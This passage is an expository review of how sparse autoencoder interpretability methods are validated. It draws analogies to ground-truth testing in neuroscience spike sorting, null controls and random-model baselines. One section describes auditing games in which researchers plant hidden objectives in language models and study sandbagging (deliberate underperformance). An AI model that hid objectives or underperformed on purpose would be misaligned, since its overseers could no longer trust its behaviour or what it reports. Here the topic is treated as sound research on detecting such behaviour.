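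Explained variance measures only how close the reconstruction is to the original, and many combinations of directions come close when the dictionary is large relative to the number of dimensions. Suppose a dictionary contains 3,200 random directions, none of them a true feature. The nearest one has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with a given activation vector, so subtracting the right multiple of it removes about $0.35^2$, or 12%, of the vector's squared length. If each of 20 such steps removed 10% of the remaining squared length, $0.9^{20}$, or 12%, would be left, and the explained variance would be 0.88 without a single correct feature. An ordinary SAE would do worse because it chooses all its latents at once instead of step by step, but it can benefit from the same redundancy.

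Uneven frequencies make the problem worse because common features contribute most of the error that training minimizes. In the uneven version of the experiment, the most common 8% of features produce about 55% of all activity, so an SAE that learned those and approximated the rest would have a respectable score. The most common 43% produce nearly 99% of activity. TopK recovered about that share of features, yet it had the same explained variance as the others.

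One reason is that an SAE with the right directions must still identify which features are active. If the encoder used the true directions as its weights, a feature with a strength of 1 would give its own latent a weighted sum of about 1. But the 20 active features would also give every inactive latent a random sum with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100}$, or about 0.45. Around 40 inactive latents would exceed 1 by chance, twice the number of active features. Training can find better weights, but each latent still depends on a single weighted sum.

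This crowding also affects how well the experiment's results apply to real models. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic test would only be harder, since their features are independent and real ones are correlated. Correlation would make the test harder, but nobody knows whether real models pack 20 active features into every 100 dimensions. If they pack in fewer, the simulation is harder than reality in an important respect. The experiment does show that high explained variance is not evidence of correct features, but its recovery rate of 7 to 9% should not be read as an estimate for language models.

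### A larger simulation with two scores

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger and in some ways more realistic simulation. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 on at once. By the same calculation as before, the random sums have a standard deviation of about 0.21 instead of 0.45, so the features are much easier to tell apart. The simulation arranges 10,880 of the features into 128 family trees. A feature in a tree can be on only when its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog", and two children of the same parent are never on together. Some features also tend to occur together, and some are much more frequent than others.

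Its direction score pairs latents with true features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages over the pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} \lvert d_j \cdot f_i \rvert$$

$L$ is the number of latents and $N$ the number of features. If two latents point along the same feature, only one can be matched to it, so duplicates lower the score. The formula Korznikov and colleagues used has no such penalty, because it depends only on whether each true feature has some latent nearby.

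The firing score compares when a latent is active with when its nearest true feature is on. It uses the precision and recall familiar from spike sorting, and combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A sorted unit with 900 matches, 50 false positives and 100 misses has an $F_1$ of 0.92 but scores 0.86 on the stricter accuracy measure used for spike sorters. The benchmark averages $F_1$ over all latents, so those that resemble no feature lower the average, unlike false units in SpikeForest.

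Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five designs with 4,096 latents each. Matryoshka had the best direction and firing scores despite poor reconstruction, and its firing score peaked at about 0.88, or 0.79 as accuracy. In every design, allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor direction and firing scores. It picks one latent at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next, much as a template-matching spike sorter does. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit's explained variance rose while its other two scores fell, as one would expect of an encoder that reconstructs its input well using the wrong directions.

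The designs rank differently between studies even on this one simulation. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, using their own experiment's settings and 20 active latents. TopK had an average similarity of 0.64, and Matryoshka came last with 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, and the two teams trained and scored their SAEs differently, so neither result refutes the other. Neither result shows which design to use on a real model.

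Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. SAEs assume that features are directions that add together, and the simulation makes this true by construction, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work in a language model. They conclude that the SAEs are at fault rather than the assumption about directions. This argument works only if the simulation is no harder than a real model in other respects, and two of its settings might make it harder. First, the SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, so training favors latents that blend several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this deliberately because they think real dictionaries are always too small and a good method should work anyway. Second, they set the overlap between directions to the level they estimate for a model with 2 billion parameters and a billion features. If such a model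 has far fewer features, its directions overlap less than the simulated ones.

They acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features, degree of correlation or depth of hierarchy, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. Their main finding held up reasonably well across the range of correlations, frequencies, strengths and hierarchies they tested. Matryoshka generally stayed ahead on recovery and Matching Pursuit on reconstruction.

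### Testing the benchmarks themselves

Researchers can also use simulated features to check whether the scores they use on real models are meaningful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs. The audit used 35 SAEs trained on the SynthSAEBench features, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels. It also included a perfect "oracle" whose 4,096 latents were true features that fired exactly when they should. Chanin then made synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests and checked whether SAEs with better direction and firing scores also did better on them. The results are rank correlations, where +1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

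Sparse probing, which picks the few latents most informative about a concept and trains a simple classifier on them, did best. When the concepts involved features common enough for the SAE to have learned, its correlation with the direction score was between +0.48 and +0.87. However, the test is too easy to distinguish between good SAEs. With 16 latents, the classifier identified single features with over 99% accuracy for nearly every SAE, though the SAEs' direction scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

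Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) failed. It trains classifiers for several related classes, such as four professions, then removes the latents that matter most to one classifier and checks whether the others still work. With the standard ten latents removed, its correlation with the direction score was −0.03. The correlation was higher, at +0.42, on features too rare for the SAE to track, where a valid test should have found nothing.

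Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) also failed, and its results depended on how many latents were removed. SCR trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher removes the latents most associated with sex. At the standard setting of ten latents, the correlation between SCR score and SAE quality was +0.65, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than the oracle. The correlation fell to −0.31 with 50 latents removed and −0.64 with 500, meaning that better SAEs tended to score worse. A likely reason is that a perfect dictionary stores the unwanted property in a single latent, so removing ten latents also deletes nine that stand for something else, and removing 500 does far more damage.

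These results depend partly on the simulation, which Chanin co-wrote. On three altered versions of it, SCR's correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, but each figure came from only five trained SAEs, so the range is uncertain. The case against the two tests is stronger because Chanin also found, without any simulation, that both can score a barely trained SAE above a finished one. Four SAEs trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B language model scored lower on TPP as training went on, when the test removed 50 or more latents. Two of them also got steadily worse on SCR at its standard setting.

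Even sparse probing tests only an SAE's encoder, because it uses when latents fire and ignores their decoder directions. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE so that every latent had the wrong one, and sparse-probing accuracy was 0.857, compared with 0.858 before. In the simulation, sparse probing tracked the direction score, presumably because the encoder and decoder of a trained SAE improve together, but it would not detect a bad decoder paired with a good encoder. The simulation could not include two other SAEBench tests. One asks a language model to describe latents in words, and the other edits facts that a model states. The synthetic features have no meaning to describe, and there is no model to edit, so a simulation can test claims about whether features exist and are detected, but not claims about their labels or use.

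### Models trained on board games

With board games, researchers can study a real trained network and still know something about what it represents. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced a small model that learned Othello only from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. It predicts legal moves accurately, which requires keeping track of which discs are where. A researcher can work out the board from the moves at any point and check whether an SAE trained on the model's activations recovers it.

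Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested sparse decomposition on known features in the Othello model and in a similar model trained on 16 million human chess games. They listed simple facts about the board, such as "there is a white knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these, one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, and Othello has 128. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways. For coverage, they found the single latent with the highest $F_1$ score for each fact and averaged those scores. For board reconstruction, they collected every latent that was at least 95% precise for some fact, then used all of them together to fill in the board.

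| Best result | Chess: coverage | Chess: board | Othello: coverage | Othello: board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Supervised linear classifier | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The gap between the two scores suggests that the SAEs split facts into pieces. Suppose three latents each respond to a different third of the positions with a knight on f3, and to nothing else. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of one third, so its $F_1$, and therefore coverage, is 0.5. Together they identify every such position, so board reconstruction is perfect. A spike sorter makes the same error when it splits one neuron into three units, and a neuroscientist would merge them. It is less clear whether the latents should be merged, because the model itself might use a latent for a knight on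 f3 in a common opening.

The random-weight rows show how much of the coverage score is possible without learning the game. Coverage uses the best of thousands of latents for each fact, so some will fit fairly well by luck or because they respond to particular moves. In Othello, the random-weight coverage score is 0.27, about half that of the trained model's best SAE. A high board reconstruction score is harder to get by chance.

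Karvonen and colleagues note that their scores depend on which facts the researcher chose to list. They also found latents for chess ideas that a list of squares and pieces would not include, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. The model may also not represent every fact that is true of the board. The SAEs' latents usually tracked whose piece it was relative to the player about to move, as in "my king is pinned", rather than its colour. So the researchers used only activations from just before White's move, when "mine" and "white" mean the same thing. Someone who scored latents for colour over all moves could have marked correct latents as failures.

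It is also uncertain how well results from games apply to language. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello model has far more features active at once than a language model. In some of its later layers, the average number of active latents was close to 128, the number of dimensions. SAEs assume that only a few features are active at a time, so Othello may be unusually hard for them.

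### Dictionaries built with supervision

For a narrow task, researchers can work out some of the features that a real language model uses. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) used GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the parts of the model responsible for this represent the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

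Makelov and colleagues computed a direction for each possible value of these attributes by averaging. The direction for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over all sentences where that is so, minus the average over all sentences:

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{next name} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

They rebuilt each activation as the overall average plus three such directions, one per attribute. To test this supervised dictionary, they replaced the real activations with the rebuilt ones to see whether the model could still do the task, and removed the rebuilt part to see whether it no longer could. They also edited single attributes, for instance by subtracting $u_{\text{John}}$ and adding $u_{\text{Mary}}$, and compared the model's next word with the one it produced when they inserted activations from a sentence that had the other name. The dictionary passed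 these tests, which makes it a better answer key than a list of board facts because it describes properties that the model has been shown to use.

An SAE can be useful without finding the same directions as the supervised dictionary, so Makelov and colleagues judged SAEs by the same tests rather than by their similarity to that dictionary. For the edits, they let a program choose one latent to remove and one to add. A dictionary with a separate latent for every combination of the three attributes, around 100,000 in all, could make any edit with such a swap without separating the attributes. To guard against this trivial solution, they recorded how much of the activation each edit replaced.

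Basic SAEs did markedly worse at editing than the supervised dictionary. TopK SAEs came close to it, as did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. Both were trained only on sentences of this one form. Basic SAEs trained on ordinary web text, the kind researchers use when they don't know in advance what they are looking for, did worse still. As a control, the team froze an SAE's directions at their random starting values. Its edits were significantly worse, so the learned directions did contribute something on this task.

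The known features cover just three attributes in one sentence template, and Makelov and colleagues could choose them well only because others had already analyzed that part of the model in detail. They tried other sets of attributes and found none that did better, but they acknowledge that they impose their choice on the SAE. They estimate that the work grows with the complexity of the task, which makes this method a poor way to check thousands of latents.

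### Planted objectives

Researchers can also put something into a language model on purpose. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to pursue an objective, and another team, which doesn't know the objective, tries to discover it with tools that may include SAEs. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes such a study, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is related work on sandbagging, which means deliberate underperformance.

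Planting an objective in a model through training is the closest interpretability comes to a hybrid recording, because both add something known to a real background. But training gives researchers much less control than inserting spikes, where they choose each spike's shape, size, place and timing. After training, they know what was rewarded and can check that the behaviour changed. They can't compute an $F_1$ score for a latent, though, because they don't know which direction in the activations carries the objective, on which tokens it is active, or whether it occupies one direction or fifty.

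Success in an auditing game is evidence about the investigation as a whole, because auditors who name the objective correctly might have learned it from an SAE latent, from talking to the model, or from reading its training data. To credit the SAE, the organizers would need to compare teams that had it with teams that had every other tool. Failure is ambiguous too, since the SAE might have contained the right latent among thousands that nobody looked at.

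Researchers could copy a hybrid recording more literally by taking activations from a real model, adding a fixed direction on chosen tokens, training an SAE on the result, and checking whether a latent appeared with that direction and timing. This would give exact scores against a realistic background, and varying the strength and frequency of the addition would show how rare a feature can be before the SAE misses it. But like inserted spikes, the added feature would be more regular than natural ones and unrelated to anything around it, and no part of the model would have learned to use it. Planting a feature through training has the opposite strengths, so the two methods would complement each other.

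### Could a probe be the second electrode?

None of these tests cover the natural features of an ordinary language model, which are the ones researchers most want to verify. A supervised probe is the obvious candidate for measuring them independently. It is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples to detect whether a property is present from a model's activations.

Probes are accurate where researchers can check them. In the board-game models, their coverage was 0.98 or 0.99, roughly twice that of the best SAEs. On SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained probes for the 4,096 most common features, and these averaged an $F_1$ of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best SAE. This shows that the simulated activations contained enough information to detect those features and that the SAEs failed to extract it.

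A probe can therefore reveal what an SAE misses. If a probe reliably detects a property in the model's activations but no latent or small group of latents tracks it, the SAE has lost that information. The equivalent in a paired recording is a neuron whose spikes the pipette records but the spike sorter misses.

Unlike a pipette, which records spike times from the cell regardless of what the experimenter believes, a probe depends on labels. These come from the experimenter, or in the simulation from the program that created the features, and the probe learns to reproduce them from the same activations that the SAE receives. If the labels combine two features, such as capital L and small l, the probe will usually learn the combination without any sign that the model keeps them apart. It may also succeed on a property that the activations contain but the model never uses. Hu and colleagues ask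 researchers to distinguish between the presence of a property in the activations and its use by the model.

Work on the Othello model shows how much a probe's result can depend on the type of probe and the labels researchers choose. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the first researchers to study the model read the board with a non-linear probe, which can combine activations in complicated ways. Later researchers found that a linear probe was enough, and that the representation distinguished the discs of the player to move from the opponent's, not black from white. A poor linear result for "black" or "white" would have reflected the choice of labels more than whether the model represented the board.

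Probes also cannot identify false latents. A latent that matches none of a researcher's probes may be an artefact or may represent a real property that nobody thought to label. Hybrid recordings leave the same doubt about units that match no inserted neuron. Neuroscientists, however, can record from another cell by placing a pipette next to it, without first guessing what the cell responds to.

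## Quality checks and null controls when the answer is unknown

In most experiments, neuroscientists have no second electrode in the cell to check their results against, just as interpretability researchers have no list of the features a language model uses. Both can still test whether the output breaks a rule that any correct answer must obey, and they can run the same analysis where there is nothing to find. For spike sorting, *Validation of neural spike sorting algorithms without ground-truth information* (2015) divides the established checks into measures of how well each unit's spikes separate from the rest and criteria based on physiology, the best known of which uses the timing of spikes.

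### Spikes that come too close together

After a neuron fires, it cannot fire again for about two milliseconds. If a unit contains two spikes one millisecond apart, at least one of them is noise or came from another cell. Such a pair is called a refractory-period violation. Most wrong spikes cause no violation because they fall at times when the neuron could have fired, so researchers have to estimate the total number of wrong spikes from the number of violations.

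Hill, Mehta and Kleinfeld (2011), in *Quality Metrics to Accompany Spike Sorting of Extracellular Signals*, give a formula for this. Suppose a unit has $N$ spikes over $T$ seconds, and a fraction $f$ of them are wrong. Each of the $N(1-f)$ true spikes has a forbidden window of length $\tau$ before it and another after it, so the windows cover $2\tau N(1-f)$ seconds in total. Wrong spikes arrive at a rate of $Nf/T$ per second. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of violations:

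$$r = \frac{2\,\tau N^2 f(1-f)}{T}$$

Here $\tau$ is the refractory period minus the short time after each detected spike when the software cannot register another. For typical cortical cells, Hill and colleagues use 3 milliseconds for the first and 1 millisecond for the second, so $\tau$ is 2 milliseconds.

For a unit with 10,000 spikes in 2,000 seconds and 10% contamination, the formula gives $2 \times 0.002 \times 10{,}000^2 \times 0.09 / 2{,}000 = 18$ violations. The unit contains 1,000 wrong spikes, but violations amount to only 0.18% of its spikes.

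The researcher counts the violations and solves for $f$. Contamination of 10% and 90% would give the same count, so the method assumes that most of the spikes come from one neuron. The largest count the formula allows for this unit is 50, at $f = 0.5$. If the count is higher, the formula has no solution, so either chance raised the count or one of the assumptions is wrong.

Many researchers skip the formula and discard units whose violations exceed a fixed share of their spikes, typically between 0.1 and 1%. This can keep a slow-firing unit that is half contaminated and reject a fast-firing one that is nearly clean. *Assessing Cross-Contamination in Spike-Sorted Electrophysiology Data* (Vincent and Economo, 2024) shows that a violation rate of 0.5% corresponds to about 5% contamination in a unit that fires 20 times a second, but about 50% in one that fires 3 times a second.

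The formula also assumes that wrong spikes arrive independently of true ones. If the contaminating neuron tends to fire when the main neuron is quiet, its spikes rarely land in a forbidden window. Vincent and Economo simulated three units with the same firing rate and the same violation rate, and their true contamination ranged from 13 to 36%, depending on how much the neurons' activity overlapped in time. A unit that merges two neurons active at different moments may have no violations. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* warns that a lack of violations does not guarantee that a unit is a single neuron.

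The counts are small, so chance also adds uncertainty. A count that averages 18 would typically vary by about 4 either way, which moves the estimated contamination between about 8 and 13%. In simulated ten-minute recordings, Vincent and Economo's estimates for single units had a typical error of 13 percentage points. The median over 1,000 units was accurate to about 3 points, so they recommend using violations mainly to judge a whole dataset. Their estimates of median contamination in 12 public datasets ranged from 3.1 to 50%. Some laboratories may have removed bad units before publishing, so the range cannot be used to rank their sorting methods.

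### Pass marks for a unit

Refractory violations reveal spikes that don't belong to a unit, but they don't show how many of its own spikes are missing. To estimate how many are missing, Hill and colleagues plot the sizes of the unit's spikes, which should form a rough bell curve. If the detection threshold cuts off the lower side, the missing part of the fitted curve gives the share of spikes that went undetected. They also estimate how much a unit's spikes overlap in shape with those of neighbouring units. For one unit, they estimated 2.6% contamination from the overlap and 12% from refractory violations. They advise reporting the larger figure.

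They wanted these estimates in every publication because readers cannot judge a result without them. If a neuron's firing seems to change by 20% between two stimuli, but 20% of the unit's spikes came from other cells, those cells may account for the change. Stating that the study included only well-isolated units does not rule this out.

Banga, Benson and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice*, turned such estimates into pass marks for a study across ten laboratories. Their guidelines, called RIGOR, contain three criteria for single units:

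| Problem | What a unit must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Contamination | More than 90% confidence that under 10% of its spikes are wrong, for at least one assumed refractory period between 0.5 and 10 milliseconds |
| Missing spikes | In a histogram of spike sizes, the lowest bar is under 10% of the tallest and less than 5 standard deviations from the average bar at the high end |
| Small signal | Median spike size above 50 microvolts |

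To pass the contamination criterion, a unit needs evidence that it is clean, not just a lack of evidence that it is contaminated. In the example above, a unit with 10% contamination would have 18 violations on average, and 12 or fewer in only about 9% of cases, so a unit with 12 violations would pass. A unit with only 1,000 spikes in the same 2,000 seconds would have 0.18 violations on average at 10% contamination, so finding none is almost no evidence that the unit is clean. Even with an assumed refractory period of 10 milliseconds, the expected number is only 0.9, so the unit fails however clean it is.

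The criteria remove real neurons as well as bad units. The limit on spike size alone would probably exclude about three quarters of the neurons in the spe-1 paired recordings. The list of units that pass is therefore purer than the sorter's full output but much less complete. Banga and colleagues say they could not test whether other criteria would have changed how reproducible the results were, and they expect researchers to adjust some thresholds for other species and brain regions.

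### Looking for a rule that latents must obey

The refractory period is a useful check because it comes from the cell's biology, not from the sorter, and applies to every neuron regardless of what the neuron responds to. Model features have no known equivalent. A feature can be active on consecutive tokens, at any strength, and alongside almost any other feature.

Sparsity is not such a rule, because the SAE's training imposes it. A TopK SAE with a limit of 32 keeps at most 32 latents active on every token, even if its input is pure noise. Spike-detection software can create the same problem. If it ignores any event within a millisecond of the last one, it removes violations without making the unit any cleaner, so Hill and colleagues subtract that time from $\tau$.

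Mutually exclusive concepts are a more promising candidate. Like refractory violations, they allow the total number of errors to be estimated from the ones that are certain. Suppose a latent labeled "Python code" is active on 10,000 tokens in a text sample, and 10% of the sample is nineteenth-century novels, which contain no Python. If 200 of the active tokens are in the novels, and the latent's wrong activations are spread evenly over the sample, about 2,000 of its activations are wrong, or 20%.

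The assumption that errors are spread evenly is much less plausible here, though. A latent for Python is more likely to activate wrongly on JavaScript than on a novel, so the estimate would usually be too low. The check also needs a label for the latent, whereas the refractory check requires no guess about what the neuron does. A latent that responds to all indented text would fail the check if it were labeled as a Python latent, even though it might track indentation perfectly.

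Concepts that exclude each other in the world may also coexist in a model. When a sentence opens with "Die", the model might represent both English and German as possibilities until the next word identifies the language. In that case, latents for both languages should be active. Board games avoid some of this ambiguity, since a square cannot hold a white knight and a black rook at once, but researchers already know the whole board and do not need an indirect check.

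The test for missing spikes is equally hard to transfer. It works because a neuron's spikes are all roughly the same size, so a histogram of their sizes looks visibly cut off when the smallest are missing. A model may represent a property at any strength, and nobody knows what shape the histogram of a latent's activations should have before a threshold removes the weak ones.

Interpretability researchers have relied instead on reconstruction error and automated label scores. Reconstruction error describes the whole dictionary, so it cannot identify a bad latent, and the SAEs in the simulations reconstructed well even though most of their directions were wrong. A label score applies to a single latent. One language model describes the text that activates the latent, and a language model then uses the description to predict where the latent will be active. A high score means the description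 predicts the activations well, but a latent that responds only to the word "the" would score very well whether or not the model uses it. To interpret a label score, researchers need to know what it would be if the model had learned nothing.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the researchers, using analysis methods standard at the time, found parts of the salmon's brain whose signal significantly predicted what was in the photographs.

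The cause was the number of tests. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes, called voxels, and the analysis tests each one separately. If a scan has 50,000 voxels and noise has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing the test in each, about 50 voxels will pass in a brain with no activity at all. Correcting for the number of tests removes nearly all of them. The salmon scan showed that the uncorrected procedure would report active voxels whether or not there were any. Findings from living brains could still be true, but the procedure's reports were poor evidence of activity until researchers added the correction.

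*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomized. Its authors ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averaged the activations for each sentence. Several components of the activations correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. These correlations resemble the salmon's voxels, and the authors expect a correction for multiple tests to remove them.

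A probe trained on the random network's activations to tell positive reviews from negative ones also did better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would not necessarily remove this result, because the network's activations, unlike the dead salmon's brain, carry information about the input. The random weights scramble the words of a review but do not erase them, so a probe can learn that the scrambled form of "terrible" goes with negative reviews, even though the network has not learned anything about sentiment.

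Chance is therefore the wrong comparison. One proposal is to run the same method on a randomized copy of the network and count only what the trained network adds. For probes, this control reportedly eliminates some false discoveries and greatly shrinks many of the remaining effects. Researchers can also randomize only one block of layers, rotate the activations at random, or use a copy saved partway through training. Each control removes something different. Randomizing one block, for instance, tests whether a finding depends on what that block learned. Neuroscientists have no comparable way to build an untrained copy of an animal's brain.

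The authors call passing such tests a low bar. They worry more that several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, in which case researchers cannot use better statistics to choose between them.

### SAEs trained on random models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this control to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with versions that had learned little or nothing. One version had its original starting weights. In another, they replaced every weight with random numbers of the same average size and spread as the trained ones. A third had random weights everywhere except in the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at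 the input.

They also needed a control that removed even the identity of the words, so they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. Two occurrences of "cat" therefore received unrelated vectors.

To score labels, they sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had a language model describe each one. They then gave the language model texts with certain tokens marked and had it judge whether the marks matched the description. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control with random token vectors stayed near 0.5. Reconstruction measures were also often similar for trained and randomized versions.

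In the smallest models, however, latents from the trained version scored clearly higher than those from the random one, as Bricken and colleagues had found in their one-layer model. In Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, SAEs on a trained model also did far better than SAEs on a random one, but that test compared latents with facts about the board. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful units, such as words, are already sparse in the input. An SAE can then find sensible latents by recovering the words, which a random network largely preserves.

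They found evidence for this in how many different tokens activate each latent. Their measure is entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$. (With base 2, the unit is bits.) A latent that responds to one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomized models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way, so their latents mostly tracked one or a few tokens.

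Entropy could therefore distinguish trained from random models where label scores could not. But the control with random token vectors had high entropy throughout because its latents responded to no token consistently, so entropy is not a quality score.

These results mean that a high average label score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned. A latent that responds to the word "cat" in a random network does detect that word, so the label "cat" is correct, even though the network never learned to detect it. The results do not show that trained and random models have the same latents, and Heap and colleagues state that some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation.

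According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the results were valid but that the automated labelling procedure partly explained them. If so, a stricter labelling test might separate trained models from random ones. The practical lesson would still hold, because researchers had been using the existing procedure to judge SAEs.

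### SAEs with parts frozen at random values

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on 3,200 artificial features. In a second part of that study, they instead kept the trained language model and stopped parts of the SAE from learning. One baseline froze the decoder directions at random values. Another froze the encoder weights, so random directions determined which text could activate each latent. A "soft-frozen" baseline let the decoder directions move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

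They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, with 73,728 latents each for Gemma-2-2B. Their headline result is that the baselines nearly match trained SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. No single baseline achieved all of these scores, as the results for one SAE design and one layer show:

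| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing score of 0.69 comes from the SAE with frozen directions, which did poorly on editing. Sparse probing tests only the encoder, and this baseline's encoder was trained. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore a better control for probing. It scored 0.64, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which is still high for latents with random encoder weights. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to the size of the dictionary, since the test picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept.

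They tested causal editing with RAVEL. The researcher takes a statement such as "Paris is in France", replaces the values of some latents active on "Paris" with values from "Tokyo", and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan while still treating the language of Paris as French. The score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others alone. An edit that does nothing would fail the first part completely and pass the second, so it should score about 0.5.

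Results from another model, Llama-3-8B, support this reading. One baseline there failed to train, explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.49 on editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.53. The editing test hardly distinguishes a working SAE from a broken one on that layer, so researchers can conclude little from a baseline that matches the trained SAE. On the Gemma layer in the table, the trained SAE scored 0.22 higher than doing nothing, while the SAE with frozen directions scored only about 0.05 higher, so learned directions evidently mattered for editing there.

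The soft-frozen SAE matched the trained one on editing, but it had considerable room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can have a similarity of about 0.6 to any other direction that training moves it toward, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.1 to that direction. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of coming within 0.8 of a given feature, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to edit with.

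They also tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 and then 0.95, and the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.71 to 0.68. They take these small changes as evidence that the test is insensitive to learning. But the score falls further, to about 0.56, when the directions cannot move at all, which suggests that it depended heavily on the movement the limit still allowed.

To score automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a description of each latent from up to 15 texts, then judged which of 100 further texts would activate it. Here too, the soft-frozen SAE, which learned when its latents should be active, did much better than the SAE with frozen encoder weights, which could not learn this. The soft-frozen SAE came close to the trained one, but only about 30% of latents with frozen encoder weights scored above 0.7.

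Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with frozen ones 30 times, across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it did significantly better on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a nonsignificant gap could still be real. Chanin reports that scores on the standard SAE tests vary more than researchers had assumed when they evaluate the same SAE again with a different random seed, so small gaps in either direction call for caution.

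Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone who introduces a new SAE design train all three baselines alongside it and compare them on each measure separately. A score of 0.72 could then be compared with the baselines' scores. This comparison still would not identify which of the 73,728 latents are genuine, because it applies to the dictionary's average and not to each latent.

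### Testing thousands of latents at once

A researcher searching for latents related to some property faces the same multiple-comparisons problem as the dead salmon scan. If none of 32,768 latents has anything to do with sentiment, a test with a threshold of 0.05 will flag about 1,640 of them anyway. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000015, makes even one false finding unlikely but misses many weak associations. Controlling the false discovery rate is a compromise that allows some false findings, as long as they make up no more than a chosen share of the list on average.

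Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with knockoffs, a method from statistics. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy that has the same relations to the other latents but carries no extra information about the property. A classifier then receives the originals and the copies together and learns how much weight to give each. The score for latent $j$ is the difference between the size of its weight and the size of its copy's weight:

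$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

If the latent has no association with the property beyond what the others provide, it and its copy are interchangeable, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. For a target rate $q$, the method chooses the lowest threshold $t$ at which

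$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W_j \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W_j \ge t} \le q$$

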